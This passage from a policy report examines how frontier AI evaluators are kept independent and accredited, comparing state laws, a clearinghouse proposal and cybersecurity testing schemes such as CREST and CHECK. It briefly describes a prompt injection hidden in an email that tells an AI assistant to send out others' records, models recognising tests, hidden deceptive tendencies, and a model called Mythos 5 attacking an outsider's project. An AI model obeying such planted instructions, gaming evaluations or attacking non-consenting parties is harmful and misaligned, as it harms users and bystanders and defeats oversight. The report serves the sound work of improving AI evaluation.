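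The complaint about authority has a straightforward remedy, since a law like the one Amodei proposed in November could stop a company from removing embedded evaluators at will. Gyges is right that until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can remove METR whenever it wants.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR also said publicly that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is some evidence of METR's independence, though not very strong evidence, because METR accepted the company's main conclusion and friendships of the kind Chiodo describes could take years to affect an evaluator's judgement.

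METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't remove any bias that comes from the evaluator's friendships. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. An accreditation body could review every evaluator's conflicts. It might get franker answers if it kept the details confidential, though many people would still resent questions about whom they live with.

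Evaluators could also rotate their staff between companies every year or so, but would then lose much of what each person had learned about a company's systems. The open letter's signatories want each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to hide a problem. An evaluator could separate assessment from decision, as accreditation bodies do. Its embedded staff would collect the evidence, and colleagues who had never worked at the company would write the conclusions. Those colleagues would have fewer friends at the company to protect, but they would depend on what the embedded staff chose to pass on.

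### How the rules compare

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum terms for independence, access and transparency when outsiders evaluate an AI company. The letter's signatories cite it as an example of how to standardise such conditions and point to early adoption by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that finds its terms too strict can look for an evaluator that has not adopted them.

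The table compares three state laws of 2026, which have legal force, with the open letter. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of the California law, which lets the state designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the Illinois act.

| Influence | Open letter | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois act |
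|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Each developer embeds several organisations | Developer chooses whether to hire one, and which | Developer chooses a registered auditor | Developer must hire an auditor, and chooses which |
| Payment | Never dependent on findings; funding must survive bad news | Market rates, never dependent on results | Reasonable pay allowed | Pay allowed, but not conditional on results |
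| Ownership | AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator | Financial relationships must not affect judgement | No interest likely to impair independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Other business | None that is significant | No operational or management dependence | No auditing of one's own work | Report gives the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts |
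| Jobs | Evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts in general | Left to the state agency's criteria | No job-seeking during the audit; 12-month limit on using the client's former staff | Report lists the audit staff and their conflicts |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | No right of access | Report states any material gaps | All reasonably necessary material, under the developer's security rules |
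| Publication | Evaluator has full editorial control, subject to limited redaction | Auditor reports yearly on its methods, funding and governance | Report goes to the developer | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

SB 813 may be less strict in practice than it looks in a table. The California agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and independence is one of the factors the law requires it to consider. No developer has to hire a designated auditor. The most useful provision may be the duty to report changes in funding every year, since an evaluator that was independent when the state designated it may not stay so. Auditors must also describe and justify their redactions in these reports and keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to GovBuddy.

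The duties in AB 1405 apply to a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic would probably fall outside that definition. From 2029, members of the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and auditors may not punish employees who report it. An evaluator's staff are often the only people who know that a client pressured their manager, so protecting them could reveal more than any declaration of independence.

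AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail those standards, which suggests the provision is not a loophole. The greater danger is that an accounting firm could meet every independence rule and still know very little about frontier models.

Illinois is the only one of these states to make large developers hire an auditor, starting in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, developers may restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on the premises. These limits protect secrets, but they also make it harder for auditors to defend their conclusions later, because only the developer has the documents.

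All three laws allow the developer to pick its auditor and pay it directly. None includes the random assignment or the central pool from the Gujarat experiment.

### When the experts are insiders

Strict independence rules can exclude the people who know the most. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term. Many AI safety researchers learned their skills at the companies they would be examining, and may not be independent enough to qualify.

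How much a rule costs depends on how widely it applies. Suppose forty people can carry out a thorough alignment evaluation, and twenty of them used to work for one of five developers, four at each. If all twenty still hold shares in their former employer, the possible rules would have these effects:

| Rule | People left to evaluate any one developer |
|---|---|
| Nobody may evaluate a former employer | 36 |
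| Nobody may hold shares in the developer under test | 36 |
| Nobody may hold shares in any frontier developer | 20 |
| Nobody may ever have worked for a frontier developer | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a ban on evaluating one's own former employer can leave the pool of evaluators largely intact. The ban on all frontier shares halves the pool at first, although people can rejoin by selling their shares. The last rule excludes its twenty people permanently because they can't undo a past job. It would also add little independence beyond the narrower rules, since a former OpenAI engineer with no shares has no obvious reason to favour Google.

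An evaluator can also use people with conflicts of interest for part of the work. A former employee could explain how a developer's training software works and suggest where to look for problems, while colleagues without such ties judged the evidence. The evaluator's report should name the adviser and her connection to the developer. This would work badly if the adviser were the only one who understood the evidence, because the others would have to take her word for it.

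The same shortage affects the people who write the rules. Under SB 813, the working groups that advise the state on its criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an evaluator could reasonably ask to see, but their employers would benefit if evaluators asked for less.

### Letting someone else choose and pay

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, calls for the disclosure of all financial relationships between auditors and developers. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a mandatory cooling-off period for people moving between companies and auditors. Several organisations could form a consortium where one lacked the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues also urge a search for ways to pay auditors that make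 them less dependent on the companies they audit. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, so the proposed rules come partly from evaluators who would be subject to them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh fill in the missing payment system in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They propose a federal clearinghouse that would:

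1. accredit auditors against minimum standards;
2. collect a fee from AI companies that opted in;
3. use the money to support auditors, including new ones;
4. assign an auditor to each audit as a neutral intermediary.

This is close to the Gujarat system, but it adds accreditation, and the outline doesn't mention routine rechecks. Accreditation matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat. A developer that can't choose its evaluator needs some assurance that the evaluator will be competent and will keep the developer's secrets.

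The clearinghouse that assigns auditors would hold a lot of power under the Federation of American Scientists' plan. It could protect an auditor from an angry developer, but it could also leave an auditor without work. The plan relies on private auditors because the Federation worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would still be under direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted a favourable report on a company could try to influence the assignment. Drawing the auditor by lot from those with the right skills and no conflicts of interest would make that harder, as long as the clearinghouse published the list of eligible auditors before the draw.

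Some proposals would give the industry more control. A plan in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common assessment fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling would weaken each company's influence over its own evaluator, but the Forum belongs to the companies, which could together stop funding an evaluator they all disliked.

Anthropic supports some outside control over developers' choice of evaluator. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. According to The Decoder, the company wants developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and proposes a system of ratings and assignment to prevent "evaluator shopping". Taken literally, "no financial ties" would rule out a fee from the developer, so this plan would also need another source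 of funding.

The clearinghouse's weakest point is that its fee is opt-in, because developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law required the audits. Congress could make the fee compulsory, and the government also has influence as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend making frontier AI audits a condition of public procurement, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence. If only audits assigned by the clearinghouse met that condition, a developer could still refuse to join, but it would lose its government contracts.

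## What cybersecurity learned from accrediting testers

Companies have long paid outsiders to break into their computer systems and report how they did it. These testers are the closest precedent for evaluators of frontier AI. Penetration testers, as they are called, look for flaws that nobody knows about yet, and their methods change as software and attackers change. When a tester finds nothing, the system may be secure or the test may have been weak.

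Suppose a system has three serious flaws. A tester who finds each flaw 80% of the time, independently of the others, will miss all three in fewer than 1% of tests. One who finds each flaw 30% of the time will miss all three in 34% of tests, and the customer will then get the same clean report as for a secure system. Smart-card laboratories have this problem too, but they work on one kind of product and share a list of attacks, while penetration testers have to test whatever the customer has built.

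### CREST and the firm's paperwork

CREST, a nonprofit founded in 2006, accredits penetration-testing firms around the world. According to CREST's *Accreditation overview*, an applicant submits its testing methods, its quality procedures, a sample contract, proof of insurance, and its policies on complaints and conflicts of interest. CREST's staff review these documents and respond within six weeks. They reserve the right to audit the firm on site but can accredit it without a visit.

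An applicant that falls short gets one chance to resubmit and can appeal against a rejection, according to CREST's *Membership FAQs*. Membership lasts a year. To renew, a firm pays a fee and confirms that it still meets the requirements. CREST also reassesses members periodically.

CREST also sets examinations for individual testers, who must recertify every three years. But a firm can gain accreditation without employing anyone who has passed one. According to *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST looks at staff members' skills, experience and any qualifications they hold. CREST acknowledges in *What's changing?* that it has not historically tied individuals' skills directly to a firm's accreditation, because it wanted testers to be able to move between employers. It has since begun asking firms to register the people responsible for accredited work.

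A customer who hires a CREST member therefore has good reason to think the firm is well run, but weaker reason to think the tester is good at finding flaws. The customer would learn more from accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, because an accreditation body must give a reason if it decides not to watch any of a laboratory's work.

CREST's members sign codes of conduct, and anyone can complain about a member. CREST considers itself obliged to pursue a complaint even if the complainant withdraws it, and it can appoint outside investigators.

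### CHECK and the finished reports

In Britain, firms that test government systems and critical infrastructure usually belong to CHECK, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC looks at a firm's work when the firm applies. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, an applicant must submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader.

The NCSC also sets requirements for individual testers. Under its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), everyone on a test team needs security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders need a higher title than team members. To keep the title, a tester must pass a recognised exam every three years, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, and is expected to do 75 hours of professional development over the same period. Team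 leaders who did not have the right title by 31 March 2025 lost their eligibility until they got it, as announced in The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*.

CHECK's most useful feature for AI is that it gives the NCSC access to firms' reports. According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), firms must send the NCSC every report on a system classified below SECRET. For systems classified SECRET or above, the customer must keep the report and show it to the NCSC on request. The NCSC checks the quality of a sample of reports throughout the year. Firms therefore can't hide bad work by showing only their good work, which AI evaluators can do by choosing what to publish. However, the NCSC shares the results of its checks only with the firm, so customers don't find out which firms did badly.

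The NCSC's older, undated *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines* describe how the NCSC responded to poor work. It told the firm to correct the problem, could monitor the firm more closely, and could start a formal dispute process if that failed. A firm that did not supply its reports could lose its membership. NCSC staff also attended some tests, which matters because a reviewer who has only the report can find weak reasoning but not a flaw that the tester missed.

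In its buyer's guide, the NCSC warns that it has not assessed any firm's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as those that control industrial equipment. A power station operator therefore has to find out for itself whether a CHECK firm understands the systems that control its turbines. An AI accreditation body could publish similar warnings, for example that it had never assessed an evaluator's work on biological risks.

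### What lasted in CHECK's rules

Comparing the older guidelines with the 2024 standard shows which requirements went out of date and which did not. Under both, testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. Both also describe nearly the same plan of attack, in which testers break in from outside, gain extra privileges and avoid detection once inside, then move to other machines and networks.

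The list of technical skills aged much worse. The older guidelines named UNIX, Windows NT, network protocols, network test tools and firewalls as the main areas of expertise, and mentioned web vulnerabilities only as a possible subject for an extra course. They carry the name of the NCSC, which the government set up in 2016, 23 years after Windows NT first came out. The NCSC had reserved the right to update the requirements "from time to time". The 2024 standard has a separate annex for web applications, which lists minimum tests.

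The NCSC now reviews the standard every autumn and aims to publish changes by the following February. Even so, the first revision, in November 2024, mostly concerned qualifications and report writing. Some parts of a technical document can age faster than others. According to a footnote, the NCSC based its definitions of terms such as "port scanning" on the output of pplx-7b-online, a small language model from Perplexity. In late 2026 that model is too outdated for serious work, but its definition of port scanning is still fine.

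The 2024 standard also has rules for disagreements with customers, which would suit AI evaluators. If a customer asks for a test that will not help it understand its weaknesses, the firm must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the firm must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The report must also list any restrictions the customer imposed. Under the same rules, an AI evaluator that advised against testing a restricted version of a model would have to report that advice and the developer's refusal to provide another version.

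### Testers of Europe's banks

Some attacks on banks exploit technical flaws and weak procedures and also deceive employees, so an ordinary penetration test of one system can miss them. The European Central Bank (ECB) therefore developed TIBER-EU, a framework in which testers imitate a real attacker against a bank's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

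DORA requires testers to be reputable, have expertise in this kind of attack, and carry professional insurance. They must also be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that the bank picks the testers, but a financial authority has to validate the choice. A bank that uses its own staff as testers must bring in external ones for every third test.

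The authority reassesses the testers' competence for every test, so it never has to rely on a five-year-old judgement. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the authority also monitors and guides each test, and the European Commission recommends at least two test managers who can challenge what the testers propose. If the work is poor, the authority can withhold the attestation the bank needs, which gives the bank a strong reason to choose good testers. An AI regulator could do the same for each evaluation of a major new model, but it would need expert staff for each one.

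Qualified testers are scarce. According to RegAlert, the European supervisory authorities got 111 responses when they consulted on the rules, and most of those that commented on the requirements for testers called them too strict for the number of testers available. Under the final rules, a bank that can show that no fully qualified tester is available may hire one who meets only some of the criteria, if the bank reduces the extra risks and the authority assesses the tester against all the criteria. This seems better than lowering the standard for everybody, because the authority knows which criteria the tester has not met.

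Under the Commission's rules, the bank also tells only a small control team about the test, because security staff who know about it are more alert than usual, which changes the result. AI evaluators would recognise this problem. Testers get at least 12 weeks for the active attack. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that one strong defence at the entrance doesn't leave everything behind it untested. Similarly, when a model fails at the first step of an attack, the imaginary laboratory could give it a working password and find out whether it can do the rest.

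### American contractors and payment cards

Three large schemes in the United States and the payment-card industry rely on assessors who mostly check security against a list of requirements.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. A cloud company hires an assessor to examine its security controls and carry out a penetration test. A2LA, an American accreditation body, accredits the assessors as inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020 and additional FedRAMP requirements. It reviews them every year and fully reassesses them every two years. FedRAMP's managers also read the assessors' reports. If an assessor's work is poor, they can require it to improve, make that requirement public, and eventually withdraw the assessor's recognition.

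The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive information for the US Defense Department. Assessors typically check a company against 110 requirements. Under the department's 2024 rule, a firm that employs assessors must gain ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation within 27 months of its initial authorisation, and government staff inspect the security of the firm's network. A lead assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The department can reassess a contractor itself, and its result overrides the private assessor's.

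The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card companies, qualifies firms and individuals to assess payment card security. Individuals must requalify every year. The council reviews samples of assessors' reports and can publicly list a firm as "in remediation" or revoke its status.

The council also approves companies that scan merchants' systems automatically over the internet. It tests these companies much more directly than it tests the people who assess merchants, who take a written exam. Every year, a scanning company must run its product against a network in which the council has planted flaws, and find them. This is a proficiency test with a known answer, like the planted-flaw tests for AI auditors. It works well for scanners because they look for known types of flaw.

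| Scheme | What assessors of the testers examine | Who decides | How often | After poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | The firm's documents, methods and staffing | CREST | Yearly renewal, periodic reassessment | Complaint, investigation, possible expulsion |
| CHECK | Reports, titles and clearances | NCSC | Samples all year; staff exams every three years | Feedback and closer monitoring; possible loss of membership |
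| DORA | Skills, reputation and insurance | The bank, with an authority's validation | Every test | The bank may not get its attestation |
| FedRAMP | The firm's competence and its reports | A2LA and FedRAMP | Yearly review, full reassessment every two years | Public remediation, then loss of recognition |
| CMMC | The firm's competence and network; individuals' experience and exams | An accreditation body, a body that certifies individuals, and the Defense Department | Individual certificates last three years | Government reassessment; loss of status |
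| Payment cards | Firms' procedures and reports; individuals' exams | PCI Security Standards Council | Yearly | Public remediation, then revocation |

### CREST's accreditation for testing AI

On 25 August 2026, CREST launched Security Testing of AI, an accreditation for firms that test other companies' AI systems. A month earlier, it had introduced requirements for firms that use AI in their own work. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said that offering such tests is different from being able to carry them out well (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

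According to Tarre, CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods and tools, its quality controls, and how it identifies risks specific to AI. The firm must also show what evidence it uses to support its conclusions. It must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both accreditations at once.

The scope covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory, software tools and anything its output affects. For example, a company's AI assistant might read customers' emails and be able to look up their accounts. An attacker might hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to send out someone else's records. A tester would check whether the assistant obeys and whether the company gave it access to records it didn't need. Testing the model alone would miss the unnecessary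 access.

CREST's general rules let firms anonymise the evidence they submit and don't require their staff to hold particular certificates. If CREST applies the same rules when accrediting AI testers, a firm could be accredited without anyone from CREST watching it test an AI system. That would be a bigger gap than in ordinary penetration testing, where customers and reviewers have had decades to learn to recognise good work.

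In CREST's July announcement, Simpson (2026) calls the requirements "technology-agnostic". That should help them last, but general wording is also easier for a weak firm to satisfy. According to IoT Insider, CREST will keep developing its standards with an AI working group of people from the industry. At the launch, though, it did not give a timetable for revising them like the NCSC's yearly one.

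The announced scope does not cover dangerous-capability or alignment evaluation. A firm could be excellent at finding ways to misuse an email assistant without knowing whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen or would deceive its developer. The skills overlap most in tests of safeguards, because a tester who can get an assistant to leak records may also be able to get a model to answer a forbidden question. A government could reasonably count the accreditation as evidence of that skill, but it would be a poor requirement for all evaluators because a team of biologists would have to qualify as penetration testers first.

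### The leaked examination material

In August 2020, internal training documents from NCC Group, a large British security firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reports that some were in a folder marked "cheatsheets", and that someone had also posted CREST's multiple-choice questions with the answers.

CREST's chairman, a director of NCC Group, stepped aside, and CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate, according to The Register's *CREST exam cheat-sheet scandal* (2020). The inquiry took a year. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people and identified 25 files of concern among about 400. The inquiry concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code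 of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had written notes based on them.

CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer. It imposed new requirements on the firm's security and procedures but did not expel it. The inquiry found no evidence that NCC Group had known about or condoned the breaches, or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that nobody established who had posted the files.

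The affair is hard to judge from outside because CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) quotes CREST as saying it had promised confidentiality to everyone who contributed. That promise was reasonable, since people in a small industry might otherwise have refused to talk. But The Register's *CREST president Ian Glover to retire after 13 years* (2021) reports an allegation by former NCC Group employees that candidates had been shown marked exam papers as part of the firm's internal culture. Readers could not compare this allegation with the investigator's evidence.

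NCC Group's peers also decided what to do about it. CREST's president, Ian Glover, told Muncaster that the investigator had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. A panel from CREST's executive, elected by the member firms, then examined the report and made the recommendations. Firms on such a panel may be lenient because they could be investigated next, or harsh because the accused is a competitor. Brian Honan, a security consultant, argued that the industry lacked ways to hold certification bodies accountable.

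The inquiry's finding about unfair advantage is also weaker than it sounds. CREST saw no anomalies that pointed to cheating, but a candidate who had studied the leaked questions might pass as comfortably as one who had studied hard. About six years passed between the breaches and the leak that exposed them, which is another reason to give AI evaluators new planted flaws in every round, without waiting for proof of a leak. CREST updated the affected exam material and now asks firms to make declarations about their training material.

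### An auditor that the browsers' maker stopped trusting

The clearest case of a sanctioned assessor, from a neighbouring part of cybersecurity, is Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which audited the Chinese certificate authority WoSign. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of websites, and browser makers require these companies to have regular outside audits.

In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete security method and had concealed its purchase of another certificate authority, StartCom. That October, Mozilla announced that its Firefox browser would stop trusting new certificates from both companies. Mozilla also announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office.

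Mozilla read the audits but had not hired the auditor. It could not take away the auditor's professional licence, but it could refuse to rely on its work, which made the office useless to certificate authorities that wanted Firefox to trust them. A government that buys AI models could likewise refuse to rely on an evaluator's work. Certificates also leave public traces, so outside researchers could look for suspicious ones and compare them with what WoSign had said. Readers of AI evaluations lack this advantage, because nobody outside an AI company can examine its training records in this way.

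Courts can also impose sanctions, but slowly. In 2015 the casino operator Affinity Gaming sued the security firm Trustwave, which it had hired to investigate a theft of card data. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had wrongly declared the breach contained, and that a second firm, Mandiant, later found the attackers still had access. Trustwave disputed the claims. Affinity could make these claims only because it had paid for another investigation.

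### Do accredited testers find more flaws?

Every scheme in the table assumes that its approved testers are better than the rest. Passing an exam and having good procedures probably help, but neither shows how many flaws a tester finds in a real system. The NCSC's standard and buyer's guide do not compare CHECK testers with others.

A fair comparison needs accredited and unaccredited testers to work on the same system for the same amount of time. Counting the flaws in their old reports would not be enough, because accredited firms may have customers with better security and so find fewer flaws, or have more time and find more.

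A 2013 experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, came close to this design. They hired 30 developers to look for flaws in the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. This is a good reason to doubt requirements that count years of experience, such as CMMC's, but it doesn't show that accreditation is useless, because the participants were freelancers reading code.

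Researchers can also compare testers on a real system without knowing how many flaws it has. Suppose an accredited tester finds 12 flaws, an unaccredited one finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. If the two worked independently and all flaws were equally easy to find, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

The accredited tester found about 60% of an estimated 20 flaws, and the unaccredited one found about 50%. Together they found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

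Estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two testers' findings relies on generous assumptions. Testers who use the same tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Comparing one pair of testers would also prove very little, since a difference of two flaws could easily be luck. But the NCSC already receives CHECK reports from many firms. If it occasionally sent two teams to the same government system, it could gradually learn how much its testers miss and whether those with higher titles miss less.

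### Confirming a flaw and ruling one out

The NCSC requires testers to confirm, whenever possible, that a flaw is real. Testers can often do this by using the flaw to break in, and the customer's staff can then repeat the steps. A confirmed flaw is strong evidence whether or not the tester is accredited.

Some findings about AI are nearly as solid, such as a transcript of a model taking a file from a simulated network without help. Others can rerun the test, although a model's behavior varies between attempts.

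Penetration testers never solved the problem of negative results, which AI evaluators also face. A clean report from even the best firm in CHECK does not prove that a system is secure. Customers accept this because they mostly buy the test to get a list of things to fix. But a developer deciding whether to release a frontier model often wants a credible statement that the model cannot do something dangerous or has no hidden tendency to do it. The evaluator's competence matters much more for that statement, because there is no finding for others to reproduce.

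Repairs to AI models are also harder to verify. After a company fixes a security flaw, a tester can repeat the attack, and if it fails, at least that route is probably closed. But if a retrained model behaves well in the same test, that may only mean it recognises the test. Banks can keep an exercise secret from their security staff by limiting who hears about it, but a developer can't reliably keep a test secret from a model.

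AI evaluations can also harm people who have no part in the test. Before a CHECK test, the firm has to warn the customer that no security testing is free of risk, make sure the customer has plans to keep its business running, and discuss any additional tools before using them. The customer can then decide whether to go ahead. The maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked in July 2026 had not agreed to any test. Because a customer's consent does not cover outsiders, AI evaluators need stricter containment rules than penetration testers do.

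Finally, when a penetration tester misses a flaw, there is a fair chance that someone will discover the mistake. Criminals may use the flaw, another tester may find it, or a researcher may report it for a reward. Mistakes about a model's capabilities can be discovered in similar ways once many people use the model. But a hidden tendency may appear only in rare situations, perhaps inside the company that built the model, where few outsiders would hear of it. An accreditation body that waited for such a case before sanctioning an evaluator could wait for years, while the evaluator kept approving new models.

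## How AI laws and schemes decide who is qualified

Suppose the imaginary laboratory had sought official recognition for testing frontier models in December 2026. In California, it would have had to wait for criteria that are due by 2028. Illinois will require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but nobody there accredits them. In the European Union, the laboratory would have had to satisfy the developer that hired it. Under the White House accord, it would not have had to meet any written requirement.

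| Scheme | Who decides | Competence to be shown | Are methods fixed? | How criteria change | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods; expert staff | No, applicants propose their own | The agency reviews them "regularly" | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency keeps a register | No entry test | No | The agency may adopt regulations | Unregistered auditors barred from 1 January 2029 |
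| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, when it hires | "Demonstrated competence" | No, but the act supplies the requirements to audit against | No accreditor maintains any | Audits from January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | No, but tests must be at least state of the art | The AI Office encourages reviews of the code | Published July 2025 |
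| White House accord | The developer | Nothing specified | No | The companies meet to agree standards | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

None of the five laws and schemes prescribes particular tests, so they won't go out of date as a list of hacking exercises would. But someone still has to judge whether an evaluator's methods are good enough, and in three of the five the company being evaluated makes that judgment.

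### California's applicants propose their own methods

SB 813 lets California designate AI auditors as independent verification organisations. According to GovBuddy's text of the law, an applicant must submit its qualifications, information that addresses the state's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the state check the rest. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the scheme, must then consider at least whether the applicant can assess a model's risks and choose suitable methods, has enough technical experts, and is independent.

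The imaginary laboratory could therefore propose its forty simulated networks, and a laboratory with something better could propose that instead. California does not have to keep a list of approved tests. In its yearly report, a designated organisation summarises its methods and describes any changes to the information in its application, but the law doesn't require approval before it changes a method.

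This is close to a flexible scope, but an accreditation body grants a flexible scope only after examining how the laboratory validates new methods. SB 813 does not mention validation. The agency can add it to the criteria, and probably should, because otherwise it would be approving methods that the organisation could replace the next day.

The agency also needs people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. SB 813 lists whom the agency may consult, including academics and AI auditors, but unlike ISO/IEC 17011, it does not require the agency to check its own competence first. A reviewer who had never tried to get a model to perform at its best could easily prefer the applicant with the longest list of benchmarks.

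Two designated organisations may also report different results for the same model. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, one evaluator would have reported 13.3% and the other 38.3%. If both were designated, a reader would have no official reason to prefer the second result. The agency could reduce this problem by asking applicants to explain how their results compare with those from other methods, and by publishing the explanations.

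The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as appropriate to reflect technological developments and emerging best practices, among other things. An earlier version of the bill required a review at least once a year, according to the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee. "Regularly" could mean much less often than that, since ISO also reviews its standards regularly, but every five years.

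The reporting rules add a delay of their own. Suppose the laboratory applies in January 2028 and California designates it that July. Its first yearly report is due no sooner than July 2029, 18 months after the application. If half of its methods become outdated every 12 months, as in the earlier illustration, then only

$$2^{-18/12} \approx 35\%$$

of the methods in its application would still be current. A good laboratory would have replaced the others by then, but the agency might be learning of the replacements for the first time.

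The July version also had more ambitious provisions, which the legislature removed. It would have created a seven-member commission that included the attorney general, the president of the state's accountancy board, and representatives of business, academia, civil society and labour. The commission would have written two kinds of standard for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Outside experts could have submitted their own safety standards, and the commission could have run voluntary pilot programmes to test whether its standards worked.

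The final law has no commission, no standards for AI systems and no pilot programmes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, and accepted the final one by 37 to 0. California now has to judge only the evaluators, which is more realistic for a state agency with little experience of frontier models. Dropping the pilot programmes is harder to defend, because the agency will have to write its criteria without a formal way to test them first.

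**When designation can end.** The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
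- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last item could cover an incident like the one at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The list does not include using an obsolete method, though the agency could treat that as conduct that casts doubt on competence. It would do better to say so in advance, because an organisation that loses its designation will probably argue that it used the methods California had accepted.

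The law's criteria concern a model "in operation", but much of Apollo and METR's current work concerns training, before a model is in operation. The criteria are only a minimum, so the agency could also require skill at examining training records. If it doesn't, it may designate organisations for evaluating models in operation, the part of the job that Apollo considers least able to catch the worst problems.

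Developers do not have to use a designated organisation, but the prospect of lawsuits gives them one incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer might pay for an audit partly to have evidence to show a jury, and jurors could trust a state-designated auditor more than its skill warrants.

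### Registration does not test competence

Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 is compulsory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without being on the state's register. The legislature originally planned to start in January 2027, according to CalMatters.

To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and gives the agency specified information. The agency issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. After each audit, the auditor gives the client a signed and dated statement that it followed the law. The official summary of the act does not mention an examination, a sample of past work or a visit by an assessor.

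The act deals with bad auditors mostly after the fact. The public can report misconduct, the agency can investigate, and a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general. This may work against dishonest auditors, but it will work less well against honest ones who don't understand AI, because their clients are pleased with the favourable reports and nobody else sees enough of the work to complain. The registration numbers on their websites may also make them look more qualified than they are.

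Licensed accountants have passed a test in accounting, not in evaluating AI. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the AI law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which must investigate. The board knows how to judge whether an accountant kept proper records, but it is much less likely to know whether she should have noticed that a developer's monitoring system was missing half of the incidents.

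The act also covers only audits of compliance with state law, so a firm that checks a developer's paperwork will have to register, while the imaginary laboratory, which measures how well the developer's model can hack, may not have to. The register could still be useful, because the state would know for the first time who was selling compliance audits of AI and could use the list to pick auditors for closer examination.

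### Illinois requires competence but has no accreditor

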